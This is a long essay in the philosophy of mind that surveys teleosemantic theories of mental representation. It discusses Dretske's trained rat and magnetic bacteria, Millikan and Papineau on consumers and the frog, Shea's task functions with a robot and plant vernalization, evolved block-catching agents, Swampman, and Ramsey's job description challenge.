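His example of a meaning that makes no difference is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would break just as well if they meant something else or nothing. The physical factor that matters is the frequency at which the glass naturally vibrates, as Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* explains. Dretske (1984) had already made the point in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* with a picture of a black horse hung over a hole in a wall. The picture has a content and a use, but a picture of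 a white cow would cover the hole equally well.

The claim that a system uses a state because of what it stands for is therefore a claim about how the system came to be organised. The state indicated F and came to control some behaviour, which it would not have done if it had not indicated F. The wood in a tree fails this test in the same way as the soprano's words. Each ring helps to hold up the crown, but it would do so equally well if the number of rings were unrelated to the tree's age. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* draws the same contrast between information that helps to explain what a system does and information that is merely "along for the ride". William Ramsey later objected that even a state that passes Dretske's test may be only a relay.

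Because the test concerns history, two physically identical rats could differ in what they represent. Suppose a surgeon, choosing at random, connects C to M in an untrained rat. Light will make this rat press the bar just as it does the trained rat, but on Dretske's theory only the trained rat represents the light. Ludwig finds such consequences implausible. He argues that if we became convinced that a person had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what that person did by citing beliefs, even though the person had no learning history.

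His more serious objection concerns the order of events. C comes to cause M because it indicates the light. It gets the job of indicating the light only once it causes M, so it doesn't represent anything before then. Its content therefore comes too late to explain why C causes M. Richardson reports a similar charge of circularity by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. He tries to answer it by arguing that the nervous system strengthens connections that carry signals and eliminates those that don't, so an indicator may acquire a job, and with it a content, before it controls any behaviour. Later learning could then make use of the content. But this goes beyond Dretske's theory, in which C gets its content by coming to control behaviour.

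I think Ludwig is right about the order, and that "because of what it stands for" really means "because of what it indicated during learning". The contrast with the soprano still holds, since C's relation to the light still explains why the rat is organised as it is.

Extending the theory from rats to people is harder. Ludwig points out that the belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to answer back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on your temperament and your other beliefs and desires. Such a belief causes no single M. Dretske could say that learning gives a belief a flexible role alongside other states, but rewarding one movement in the presence of one light is a poor model of how that happens.

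### How a job makes error possible

Suppose that after the training a camera flash triggers C while the light in the box is off. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. C is false because it has failed at its job of indicating that the light is on. What C indicated during training fixed its content, so that content does not expand to "the light is on or a camera has flashed". The content can even be false when there is no object for it to be about. Dretske's later paper *Experience as Representation* compares this to a radar that misrepresents an aircraft as approaching.

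This solution works only if there were no camera flashes during training. If flashes had also triggered C then, C would not have indicated the light in the strict sense. Fodor's objection about the aeroplane therefore applies here too, since a flash would have triggered C if there had been one. Dretske replies that indication can hold locally. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in his own neighbourhood, but not in one where animals regularly lean on the buttons. Possibilities that don't arise in a place don't affect what a state indicates there, so a state can acquire its job under favourable conditions and misrepresent when conditions change.

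### What the magnets in bacteria represent

Dretske's test case for error was a group of bacteria that contain chains of tiny magnets. The chains line the cells up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the Northern Hemisphere, the field lines slope down towards the north, so a bacterium that follows them north also moves down, towards the mud. Southern bacteria swim south, which also takes them down. In Dretske's version of the case, this keeps the bacteria away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill them. If someone moves a northern bacterium to a southern ocean, or reverses the field around it with a bar magnet, it swims up and dies.

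Whether the bacterium has misrepresented anything depends on what job its magnets have. If their job is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they have failed, and the bacterium dies because of an error. If their job is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have succeeded, and the bacterium dies because it is in the wrong place. Both answers are reasonable, because the magnets respond only to the field, but this response has been useful only because it leads the bacterium to oxygen-free water. Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state's content is determined by what it does for the organism that uses it, chooses the first answer, as the lecture notes *PHL471* explain. Dretske thought that nothing in so simple an organism could rule out the second, and therefore that the bacterium was not a clear case of misrepresentation.

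He then asked what would have to be added to the bacterium. In the first of the steps Richardson sets out, the bacterium gets a light sensor as well as its magnets, and both control a single internal state that makes it swim down. Light is stronger near the surface, so either sensor alone can now keep the bacterium safe. Both signals are linked to oxygen levels, and the state can make the bacterium swim down without any signal from the magnets, so it is hard to maintain that the state's job is to indicate the magnetic field.

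A critic can reply that the state indicates "a magnetic field in this direction or bright light", which is the disjunction problem again. Dretske answered by supposing that the organism can learn to associate new signals, such as a taste or a temperature, with the danger, so the list of signals that trigger the state keeps growing. If the content were the list, it would change with every new association. We normally suppose that content is more stable, and that a child who learns a new way to recognise cows has not changed what "cow" means. Dretske concluded that the state indicates the harmful condition itself.

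This argument is close to Fodor's reply about retinal images, since both rely on there being no fixed set of signals for the content to be about. It gives a good reason to say that the content is oxygen rather than any list of signals the organism uses at one time. It is less effective against a critic who denies that such a simple state has stable content, because it assumes that the content is stable. It also implies that an organism that cannot learn does not represent in the full sense. Artiga disagrees in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, arguing that many detectors (states that one kind of stimulus sets off) are genuine representations and can misrepresent.

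Real magnetic bacteria are more complicated than Dretske's. Hussain compares the field to a railway track, which a train can follow in either direction. The bacteria monitor how the oxygen concentration changes as they swim and choose a direction based on that. It is therefore more natural to say that the magnets only provide a line to swim along, while something else in the cell tracks oxygen. *Bacterium found to have strange magnetic personality* (2006) also reports that some bacteria don't follow the usual rule about north and south. The simplified case is still useful as a thought experiment, but it doesn't describe what the magnets do in nature.

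### Which of the things C indicates does it represent?

Complex organisms raise a similar problem. Stich asks what the state C in the trained rat represents. In his version of the box, the experimenter closes one switch to turn on the light and another to connect the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that the laboratory has electricity, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. C can indicate the connection to the dispenser without being caused by it because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske holds that two things with a common cause can indicate each other, provided that they don't go together merely by coincidence. Stich is willing to say that C does not have the job of indicating the power supply, but he finds nothing in the ordinary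 idea of a function that decides between the more plausible candidates.

Dretske's answer in *Explaining Behavior* is that, of the many things C indicates, it represents only the one that explains why C came to cause M. This test does not clearly favour the light. If the light had come on at random, with no connection to the dispenser, C would still have indicated the light but would not have come to control the bar. If a buzzer had replaced the light, a state that indicated the buzzer would have come to control it instead. In both cases, what matters is whether a state indicates that pressing the bar will produce food, so by Dretske's test this seems at least as good a candidate for the content of C as "the light is on".

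He could reply that C indicates the food only by way of the light. But C also indicates the light only by way of a pattern on the retina, and he doesn't want C to represent that pattern. His argument about multiple signals may rule out the retinal pattern, since the light produces different patterns as the rat moves around. But it can't show that C represents the light rather than the food, because the two go together throughout the training.

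For a rat, one might accept that the content is somewhat indefinite. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's theory describes something important about animal behaviour, namely how an animal's history connects an internal indicator to a useful response. They doubt that it works for human belief, which can be very specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but not that his mother would be, although Jocasta was his mother. A theory that cannot distinguish the light from the food is unlikely to distinguish these two beliefs.

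### Monarchs and viceroys

Indefinite content also threatens Dretske's account of error, as his own butterfly example shows. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the plants they eat, and a bird that has tasted a few learns to avoid them. In the example, viceroys do not taste foul, but birds avoid them because they look like monarchs. Real viceroys also taste bad to birds, but this does not affect the argument. Lockery and Stich imagine a bird that has eaten several foul monarchs, a viceroy or two and one harmless monarch. Its internal state C now makes it avoid anything that looks like a monarch. C might represent foul-tasting monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys.

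They argue that Dretske's test is too narrow because it selects only the foul-tasting monarchs, the ones that taught the bird to stay away. Suppose the rat gets food for only some of the presses it makes while the light is on. By the same reasoning, C would represent only the flashes that led to food, though the rat cannot tell these from the others and responds to all of them. But if C represents everything that triggers it, the bird is never wrong.

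The first half of this argument is weaker than the second. If an animal can't tell two things apart, it doesn't follow that it represents both, because an animal's mistakes usually involve things it can't tell apart. The narrow content would also have the advantage of making the bird wrong about viceroys. But Dretske can't appeal to it, because harmless butterflies triggered C while the bird was learning. C therefore never indicated foul-tasting monarchs in his strict sense, so it cannot have acquired its job by indicating them.

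Stich's 1990 paper takes up the strict sense. He imagines a region with monarchs throughout and viceroys that become steadily rarer from one end to the other, until there are none. A bird's state C indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, and monarchs or viceroys where viceroys are common. Stich sees no principled way to draw the line between these two areas. When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, the bird may have mistaken it for a monarch, or correctly recognised it as something that is either a monarch or a viceroy.

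Dretske replied in the same year that indication requires perfect reliability, so C indicates monarchs only where there is no chance of meeting a viceroy. Richardson objects that no place meets this condition, since a strong wind might always carry a viceroy in. If Dretske means that the chance must be negligible, we need to know how small a chance counts as negligible, which is Stich's question again. Dretske admitted that he had no principled answer but said that the same difficulty affects many areas of philosophy.

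That reply is fair as far as vagueness goes, since some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from others. But the requirement of perfect reliability has a stranger consequence, because it lets the theory allow for errors only when they are rare. According to the theory, a bird that learned among monarchs alone makes a mistake when it avoids a single stray viceroy, while a bird that learned among both kinds never does, even though it avoids harmless viceroys every day.

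Philosophers have proposed many other ways to make content more definite, but according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the problem has done more than most to persuade people that the whole project may fail.

### Whether reliability is what earns a state its job

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1992 that Dretske's two ingredients, reliable correlation and biological function, do not combine to produce representation. A simple calculation shows how one can be present without the other. Suppose that 1,000 shadows pass over a small bird and 10 of them belong to hawks. The bird loses 1 unit of feeding time each time it crouches, and an average of 100 units each time it fails to crouch under a hawk.

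One possible internal state occurs in response to 5 of the 10 hawks and to nothing else, so it is perfectly reliable and indicates hawks in Dretske's strict sense. A bird that crouches only when this state occurs loses 505 units: 5 from crouching and 500 from ignoring the other 5 hawks. Another possible state occurs in response to all 10 hawks and to 190 harmless shadows. It is a false alarm 19 times out of 20, but a bird that relies on it loses only 200 units, all from crouching. Natural selection will favour the second state, and a biologist would naturally call it a hawk detector that often gives false alarms.

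Dretske can't describe it this way. The state never indicated hawks in his sense, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating them. At most it indicated "a hawk or one of those other shadows", and then none of the 190 alarms is false. On a weaker definition like Scarantino's, the state would indicate hawks, but it would also indicate large birds of any kind. The benefit of crouching is what singles out hawks, since crouching does more good than harm only when a hawk is overhead.

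## The view that use in completing tasks fixes what a state represents

In the hawk example, the benefit of crouching determines what the bird's state is about. Ruth Millikan had based a theory on benefits of this kind in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* describes the book as the first full formulation of teleosemantics. Dretske looked at what a state indicated while it was acquiring its job, whereas Millikan asks what has to be true for the state's consumer to do its own job. The consumer is the part of the system that takes in the state and acts on it.

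### What the consumer needs

On this theory, a state represents the condition that must hold for the behaviour it prompts to achieve the consumer's purpose. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates this with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the watching bees then fly off in a direction and for a distance that match the dance. Suppose two seconds of vertical waggling send them 400 metres towards the sun. The trip serves its purpose only if there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, so that is what the dance represents. The watching bees need only a disposition to fly to the matching place, and don't have to understand anything.

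Millikan adds that the behaviour must succeed in the normal way, meaning the way that explains why natural selection preserved it. This rules out lucky successes. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and comes across a pool halfway there. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief that there is water in the stream is still false.

The normal way need not be the most common way. Fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so, because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm still exist. A state can therefore represent something that is rarely present when the state occurs. Papineau's example is the vervet monkey, which looks up when another monkey gives the alarm call for eagles. Even if clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of these calls, the call means "eagle", because looking up benefits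 a monkey only when there is an eagle. Given the losses in the hawk example, crouching does more good than harm overall as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is genuine, so a state that was false 98 times out of 100 could still represent hawks.

Millikan also argued that carrying information cannot be the function of Dretske's indicators. On the historical account of functions, a thing's function is one of its effects, but whether a state carries information depends on its causes, not its effects. This is a good argument against the claim that the state itself has this function, but a weaker one against the claim that the mechanism behind the state has it, because a mechanism can produce states that match the world.

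A belief that is useful because it is false is a harder case for Millikan's side. Papineau supposes, without claiming that this is true, that most people overestimate their own social standing and that this keeps them enterprising. The belief that one is popular would then have one of its useful effects only in people who are not popular. He replies that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling, and that only the function of guiding action fixes its content. For example, if the belief leads someone to enter a popularity contest for a $100 prize, they will win only if it is true.

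### Fly, food or small dark thing

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark moving things. Most of them are flies, but a healthy frog will also snap at a speck of dirt. Fodor asked in 1990 why we should say that the state that causes the snap represents flies, when we could just as well say that natural selection designed the frog to respond to small, dark moving things. On the second description, the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at dirt.

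Millikan argues that the frog's state represents food. Snapping helped the ancestors of today's frogs only when it put something nourishing in their stomachs, whatever its colour. Papineau agrees that the benefit is what counts, but points out that it is hard to justify stopping at food. Catching an insect helps only if the frog swallows it, swallowing helps only if nutrients reach the blood, and nutrients help only if the frog survives and breeds. The state could equally represent a stomach filler or a "reproduction enhancer".

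Papineau borrows an idea from Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, to settle which of a system's effects fixes what its states represent. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if the blood lacks oxygen because the lungs have failed, the heart has still done its job. Its specific function is the most immediate thing it is supposed to do, which is to pump. The system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue has likewise done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow or digest it. The frog's state belongs to that system, so it represents a flying insect in a certain direction. Papineau had earlier thought the content was indeterminate, and he credits Neander's idea with changing his mind.

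This rules out the later stages better than it rules out food. Catching a fly and catching a piece of food are the same event under two descriptions, so neither is more immediate. To choose between them, we can consider cases where only one description applies. Ancestral frogs would have done just as well on nourishing beetles as on flies, and they would have starved on flies without nutritional value, which favours Millikan's answer, food.

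Neander used the idea of specific functions to argue that the frog represents a small dark thing. According to Papineau, she assumed that no part of a healthy animal malfunctions merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud has made no error, so its state must be true of the mud. Papineau rejects the assumption. Neander's later work relies more on how scientists explain the capacity to catch prey. According to Shea, Neander breaks this capacity down into the contributions of its parts, one of which has the function of responding to small dark moving objects.

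Much of the disagreement is over what the content should explain. Explaining how the frog's visual system selects a target requires mentioning size, darkness and movement, because the cells respond to these. Food has to be mentioned to explain why the frog got a meal from one snap and nothing from another. Neander's content suits the first kind of explanation, but it implies that the frog very rarely misrepresents anything. The frog's state would be accurate even if it were caused by a pellet rolling past, and would be false only if it occurred with no small dark moving thing in view.

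Paul Pietroski devised a case in 1992 to show that looking only at benefits can go too far. Imaginary creatures called kimu have one enemy, the snorf, which hunts them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them. These kimu climb hills towards the red sunrise, and the snorf are bad at climbing, so the mutation spreads. By the consumer's standard, the new state represents the absence of snorf, even if no kimu with the mutation has ever detected a snorf. Pietroski thinks it plainly represents red. Papineau replies that readers imagine the kimu with ordinary colour vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. A state that served all those purposes might well represent red. But if all the state ever does is send the kimu away from snorf, Papineau sees nothing wrong with saying it represents safety.

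### Tasks in place of consumers

Shea thinks that appealing to consumers works well for signals between animals, such as bees or monkeys, but less well for brains. Brain wiring runs forwards, backwards and sideways, which makes it hard to find one part that takes in representations and turns them into behaviour. He also doubts that natural selection provides enough functions. Someone who often hears a loon, a water bird, will learn to recognise its song. The learning mechanism evolved to find useful patterns of any kind, so its evolved function doesn't settle whether the new state is supposed to track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

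Shea therefore starts from what the whole system achieves. He calls an outcome a task function if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilised it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, a squirrel robustly reaches a bird feeder if it gets there despite wind, a thin branch and a collar designed to keep squirrels off. A ball that constantly shakes itself will also reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but this isn't robust in Shea's sense because the ball is not responding to anything.

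An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Shea allows three ways for this to happen: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contribution to the survival of the individual organism. All three apply to a mountain chickadee that finds the food it has hidden. Its ancestors bred because they could do this, it has learned from its own successes, and the food has kept it alive. Not all three are needed, since a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain acquires a task that does nothing for its survival. Deliberate design can also give a system a task without stabilisation, so a robot built to find a power source and blow itself up has one.

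To perform a task, a system may exploit a relation between its internal states and the world. Shea first discusses correlation, in which the state of one thing changes the probability of a state of another, much as Scarantino defines information. A system can exploit a correlation only if the first state also raises that probability throughout some region, or lowers it throughout, and does so for a single reason. If someone falls ill after eating meat that bacteria have turned a certain shade of green, and then avoids leaves of the same shade that happen to contain an unrelated poison, the person is right about the leaves only by accident. Tree rings are Shea's example of a correlation that extends to new cases. Someone who has learned from a few young trees that the number of rings matches a tree's age can apply this rule to a trunk with 42 rings, because the same process of growth produced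 them all.

The other relation is structural correspondence, in which the relations among a set of internal states match the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. In Shea's theory, either relation contributes to content only if it helps explain how the system performs its task.

### A robot on a workbench

Shea shows how the pieces fit together with an imaginary robot that moves along a line and has to recharge at a power source. Say that the source is at position 10. The robot has a register r that rises with its position and another, t, that holds a fixed value. It computes the difference

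δ = t − r

and sets the speed of its wheels accordingly, stopping when δ is zero. At first t varies at random and the robot stops in all sorts of places. One day it happens to stop at the power source, and recharging fixes t at 10. From then on, if someone puts the robot at position 3, δ is 7 and the robot moves until it reaches the source.

The robot reaches the source because r correlates with the robot's position, t with the location of the source, and δ with the distance between them. These are the contents of the three states. If dirt on a sensor adds 2 to r, the robot will stop at position 8, where r is 10, and will fail to recharge because r misrepresents its position.

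These states also carry other information. The value of r correlates with activity in the sensor that feeds it and, if there is a lamp at one end of the bench, with the brightness of the light. These correlations can also help explain how the robot reaches the source, but only together with the fact that sensor activity or brightness varies with position. Shea takes the content to be the correlation that explains success without an intermediate step, which he calls unmediated explanatory information.

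This test also seems to answer Stich's question about what state C represents in the trained rat. C's correlation with the light explains why the rat gets fed, but only because the light goes with the food. By Shea's test, C should therefore represent that pressing the bar will produce food. Shea accepts that some vagueness remains. Nothing about the robot determines whether t represents the location of a power source or of a place worth reaching, because for this simple robot the two are always the same place.

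### Why there have to be goals

All of this depends on the robot having somewhere it is supposed to go. Shea asks us to imagine that an earthquake in a workshop assembles an identical robot by chance. It moves along the bench and stops at position 10. Then a jolt changes t, and the robot always stops at position 6 instead. We could say that it now fails to reach 10 because t is wrong, or that it has a new destination and reaches it. Nothing about the robot favours either description, so there is no failure for a misrepresentation to explain.

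If we add a power source at 10 and the robot recharges there a few times before the jolt, then it is still running partly because it reached 10. This gives us a reason to call stopping at 6 a failure. For Shea, reaching 10 counts as success because having reached it before helps to explain why the robot persists and still behaves as it does. He doesn't claim that the robot ought to reach 10 in any moral or rational sense.

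A goal isn't enough for representation, however. When someone pulls a rifle's trigger, the firing pin moves and a bullet leaves the barrel, as the designer intended. We could say the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would add nothing to the mechanical explanation, in which each event causes the next. Shea wants an account of content that shows why mentioning content gives a better explanation than the causal chain alone. He thinks it does so when a system reaches the same distant result from many different inputs, because listing the separate causal chains would miss what they have in common. He classes Dretske's magnetic bacteria with the rifle, at least as philosophers usually describe them.

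### Two records in plants

Trees and weeds both keep a physical trace of the past that a biologist can read. In thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, the trace also affects what the plant does. Many wild strains germinate in autumn, spend the winter as a flat rosette of leaves and flower in spring. A gene called *FLC* delays flowering by producing a protein that blocks the genes that start it, and a few warm days in October do not remove the block.

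Weeks of cold do remove it, in a process called vernalization. During the cold, cells add chemical marks to the proteins around which the DNA of *FLC* is wound, and these marks shut the gene down. Each copy of the gene is either on or off, but more cells switch it off the longer the cold lasts, so the silencing is gradual in the plant as a whole. The cells keep the gene off when warm weather returns and pass this state on when they divide, but it becomes active again in the next generation of seeds. The cold makes the plant able to respond to other signals that help set the date of flowering, especially the lengthening days of spring.

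Shea's conditions give different results for the two traces:

| Condition | Number of rings in a trunk | Share of cells with *FLC* switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates with something for a single reason | Yes, with the tree's age | Yes, with the weeks of cold |
| Affects what the plant does | No, nothing in the tree depends on the number | Yes, it allows flowering |
| Contributes to a stabilised outcome | No, though the wood itself does | Yes, natural selection favours flowering after winter |
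| Contributes to a robust outcome | No | Arguably, since flowering depends on both cold and day length |
| The correlation explains success | No, the wood would work as well at any count | Yes, flowers open after the frosts because the gene goes off over a winter |

Tree rings thus meet only the first condition. Millikan's theory excludes them too, since the tree has no consumer for the count.

Millikan and Papineau would have little reason to deny that vernalization involves representation. The machinery that silences *FLC* produces the state, the genes that start flowering consume it, and flowering leads to seed only if it happens in the right season. The state should therefore represent that winter is over. Shea has doubts about applying standard teleosemantics to brains, but he allows that it may work well for signals inside the body, such as hormones, which offers a reply to the objection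 that flowering is not behaviour.

It is less clear whether Shea's own theory covers vernalization. He says that a plant that scatters its seeds in all directions produces a robust outcome if it uses several cues about the season to time the release, and a plant that combines cold with day length to time its flowering looks similar. But he also says that development can be robust without any representation, as with the backup mechanisms that determine an animal's sex. He treats slightly different temperatures as one type of input, so responding to five weeks of cold as well as six would not make flowering robust. The causal chain from cold to gene silencing to flowering can also look much like the one from trigger to firing pin to bullet, though the silenced gene makes the plant respond to a winter that has already passed. Since Shea holds that robustness and explanatory value both come in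 degrees, the most natural verdict within his theory is that vernalization is a marginal case.

If the gene's silenced state is a representation, it can be wrong. A grower who keeps seedlings in a cold room for six weeks in summer can make them flower in autumn. If the silenced state represents that winter is over, it is false in these plants. If it represents six weeks of cold, it is true, and the plants flower at a bad time because the grower has broken the usual link between cold and winter. As in the dispute about the frog, Millikan's reasoning supports the first reading and Neander's supports the second.

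### Agents that evolved to catch blocks

In a plant or an animal it is hard to measure how much an internal state adds to what the senses are already providing. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, did so in simulated agents. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose stored image correlates with the scene only because it copies what the sensor received. They therefore defined representation as the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what the sensors carry at that moment:

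R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the state of the rest of the agent's network. R is the uncertainty about the environment that remains when we know the sensors, minus what remains when we know the rest of the network as well. R is zero for the camera. Suppose the sensors currently show a pattern that large and small objects produce equally often, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about size. If the network has stored an earlier glimpse that showed the object's size, R is 1 bit.

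Each agent sat on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid while a block fell diagonally towards it. It had to catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. Its four sensors had a gap of two squares in the middle, so most sensor patterns did not reveal the block's size. No single pattern showed which way the block was moving, so the agent had to compare what it sensed at different times. Marstaller and colleagues used two kinds of network, both with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal ones. Artificial neural networks combined their inputs as weighted sums, while "Markov brains" used logic gates. A program copied the more successful networks with random mutations for 10,000 generations, and the team repeated this 200 times for each kind.

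In 18 of the 200 runs, the Markov brains evolved to handle all 80 starting positions correctly. The best neural network handled 77. Average R rose over the generations in both kinds and reached a higher level in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with higher R tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.55. In the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the weighted sums made it harder for these networks to store facts about the environment.

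R was higher for the state of the environment two steps earlier than for its present state, which fits a task that requires memory. The team also calculated R separately for facts such as the block's size and direction of movement. Some nodes carried information mainly about one fact, and others about several.

Marstaller and colleagues present R as a way to tell the information that a system uses as a representation from information that is merely present in it, but R only partly does this. It excludes information that the sensors already provide, but includes information in an internal node even if that information affects nothing. Tree rings would score very well, because almost none of their information about the tree's age is available from its current responses to light and temperature. Another of the team's measurements is more closely related to use. As the Markov brains evolved,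 the information that sensor readings carried about the next movement rose and then fell, which suggests that internal states were increasingly guiding the agent. This and the link between R and performance make it likely that the better Markov brains used much of what R measured, but neither shows which stored facts a given brain relied on. In the neural networks, higher R did not go with better performance, even though some networks performed almost perfectly, which is a reason not to infer use directly from R.

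### Swampman

The simulated agents had a history of selection, but in 1987 Donald Davidson described a creature without one. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and finds his way home as the original would. But no process selected his internal states for anything, so according to Millikan's theory they represent nothing, however long he lives.

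Some defenders accept this and say that a good theory may overrule common sense, as biology did when it stopped counting whales as fish. Papineau instead compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O, which is a claim about what water actually is. Imagining a watery liquid with a different composition doesn't refute that discovery. Similarly, he argues, all the systems that actually represent things have a history of selection, and imagining an exception doesn't change that. He admits that if Swampman really turned up, teleosemantics would be false.

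Shea's theory needs less history. He imagines two macaques that lightning has just produced. One reaches accurately for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At the moment of creation, Shea says, there is no real sense in which one is getting it right and the other wrong, so there is nothing yet for representations to explain. Once they start living, the first macaque gets grapes, which keep it alive and reinforce the way it reaches. Getting grapes becomes a task function, and the states that guide its arm acquire content. Swampman, likewise, would lack content only for a short time. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that this matters for artificial systems too, since Shea's functions can come from learning or design, without biological evolution.

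A critic could object that the first macaque's first reach already looks like a success because the grape will feed it, and that functions could therefore depend on an outcome's likely future benefits to the animal. Shea gives two reasons for basing functions on past benefits instead. First, almost anything an animal does would help it survive in some circumstances, so there would be far too many future-based functions unless something limited the circumstances. Second, the benefits of earlier reaches can explain why the animal reaches now, but the later benefits of this reach can't.

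The second reason is better, because a critic could limit the circumstances by counting only those the animal is likely to meet. Even so, Shea's reply leaves only a brief period without content at the beginning, which is much easier to accept than a lifetime without it. But the reply covers only the simpler states his theory is about. He sets aside conscious experiences and ordinary beliefs, which are what make most people sure that Swampman has a mind.

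### A map that leads its owner astray

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success at all. He imagines using a map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way and turning right only half the times the map shows he should. He would reliably get lost, but he thinks it would be absurd to say that misusing the map stops it from being a map of Toronto.

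On Yetman's own account, an internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour may robustly succeed or robustly fail. These conditions still exclude a map that someone can use only to mop up milk, since the information on it would make no difference to the mopping. They exclude tree rings for the same reason.

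The example is less damaging to Shea than it looks. A paper map has its content because a cartographer gave it one, and Shea says that such content comes from people's intentions and does not depend on task functions. His theory also allows a system to keep a task function that it can no longer perform. If a rat has learned its way around a maze and an injury then makes it turn left where it used to turn right, its internal map can still represent the maze, because the map acquired its content while the rat was finding food.

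The two accounts really disagree only about internal states that have never contributed to any success. One example would be a rat whose brain has always contained an accurate map of its surroundings but has always read it back to front, so that the rat survives only because someone feeds it by hand. Yetman can say that the rat has a good map and uses it badly, but Shea can't say this on the basis of finding food, because the map has never helped the rat find any. Yetman's description relies on our knowing which way round the rat should read the map. If we ignore rats' need to find food, we could equally say that the rat correctly follows a map of a mirror image of its surroundings.

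## The view that detecting something is not representing it

Millikan's and Papineau's theories imply that a frog's snap signal, a hormone and perhaps a silenced gene all represent something. Several philosophers think these theories are far too permissive. They accept that such states vary reliably with outside conditions, that evolution, learning or an engineer put them to use for that reason, and that the organism or machine would do worse without them. But they deny that all this is enough to make a state a representation.

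### The job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) traces his doubts to his time as a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing influential artificial neural networks. He kept asking how the units in these networks functioned as representations, and people often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing.

Ramsey turned this complaint into the job description challenge, which requires anyone who says that a state is a representation to explain, in physical or computational terms, how the state functions as one. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, imagines a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. The physiologist might describe the hormones and tubes in full detail, and we could still ask why any of it counts as representing.

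Most theories of content explain why a state is about flies rather than specks, but they tend to assume that the state is about something. Millikan, for example, holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for them. Morgan reports that Ramsey sees no more reason to call this function representational than to call filtering blood representational. Other critics have objected that, on Millikan's view, saliva would represent food and some interactions between trees would have content.

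Ramsey starts from things that people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, books, hand signals and compass needles. They are about something, they can be wrong, and what they are about affects what they cause, as when a driver turns left because the map shows a left turn. A map has these features because someone reads it. A brain has no reader inside it, and supposing there were one would only raise the question of how that reader's own representations work. A theory of the brain therefore has to show how a mechanism could have these features without a reader.

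Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that an answer can be so strict that it excludes states that scientists usefully treat as representations, or so lax that the claim that the mind uses representations becomes trivial. Ramsey worries mainly about answers that are too lax.

### Relays

Ramsey worries most about detectors, which he calls receptors in the chapter *The receptor notion and its problems*. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but nobody concludes that its job is to represent them. The sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands, but its role is to turn the water on, like the handle on an ordinary tap. Saying that the sensor recognises the hands would not help us understand the tap any better. Ramsey thinks many of the states that neuroscientists and network modellers call representations are relays of this kind.

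Dretske hoped to exclude such cases by requiring that a state have the job of indicating something. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that this requirement doesn't help, using the firing pin of a gun as an example. When the pin touches the cartridge, somebody has probably pulled the trigger. Gunmakers include the pin because of this link, which lets a person choose when to fire. So on any definition of indication that tolerates exceptions, the pin indicates a pull and has the job of doing so. Yet, as Shea also argues, calling the pin a representation adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. If someone drops an old revolver and it goes off, Dretske's theory even seems to imply that the pin has falsely represented a pull.

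Ramsey concludes that a system can use a state because the state covaries with something, without using it as a representation of that thing. Morgan reports an example in which someone plants a tree where it will give shade at a particular time of day. The plan relies on how the shadow depends on the sun's position, but the person uses the tree for shade rather than for information. The shadow would stand for something only if the person used the tree as a sundial to tell the time.

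One test of this contrast is to ask what could replace the tree. A watch could replace the sundial, because only a reliable link with the time matters there, but a watch can't shade a bench. By this test, the metal strip in a thermostat is more like the sundial than the shade, since any part that varied with the temperature and could close the switch would work as well. The shade is therefore a weaker objection to Dretske than Ramsey supposes. The firing pin is a harder case for Dretske, because a gunmaker could replace it with an electrical contact, and hardly anyone would say that either part represents the trigger.

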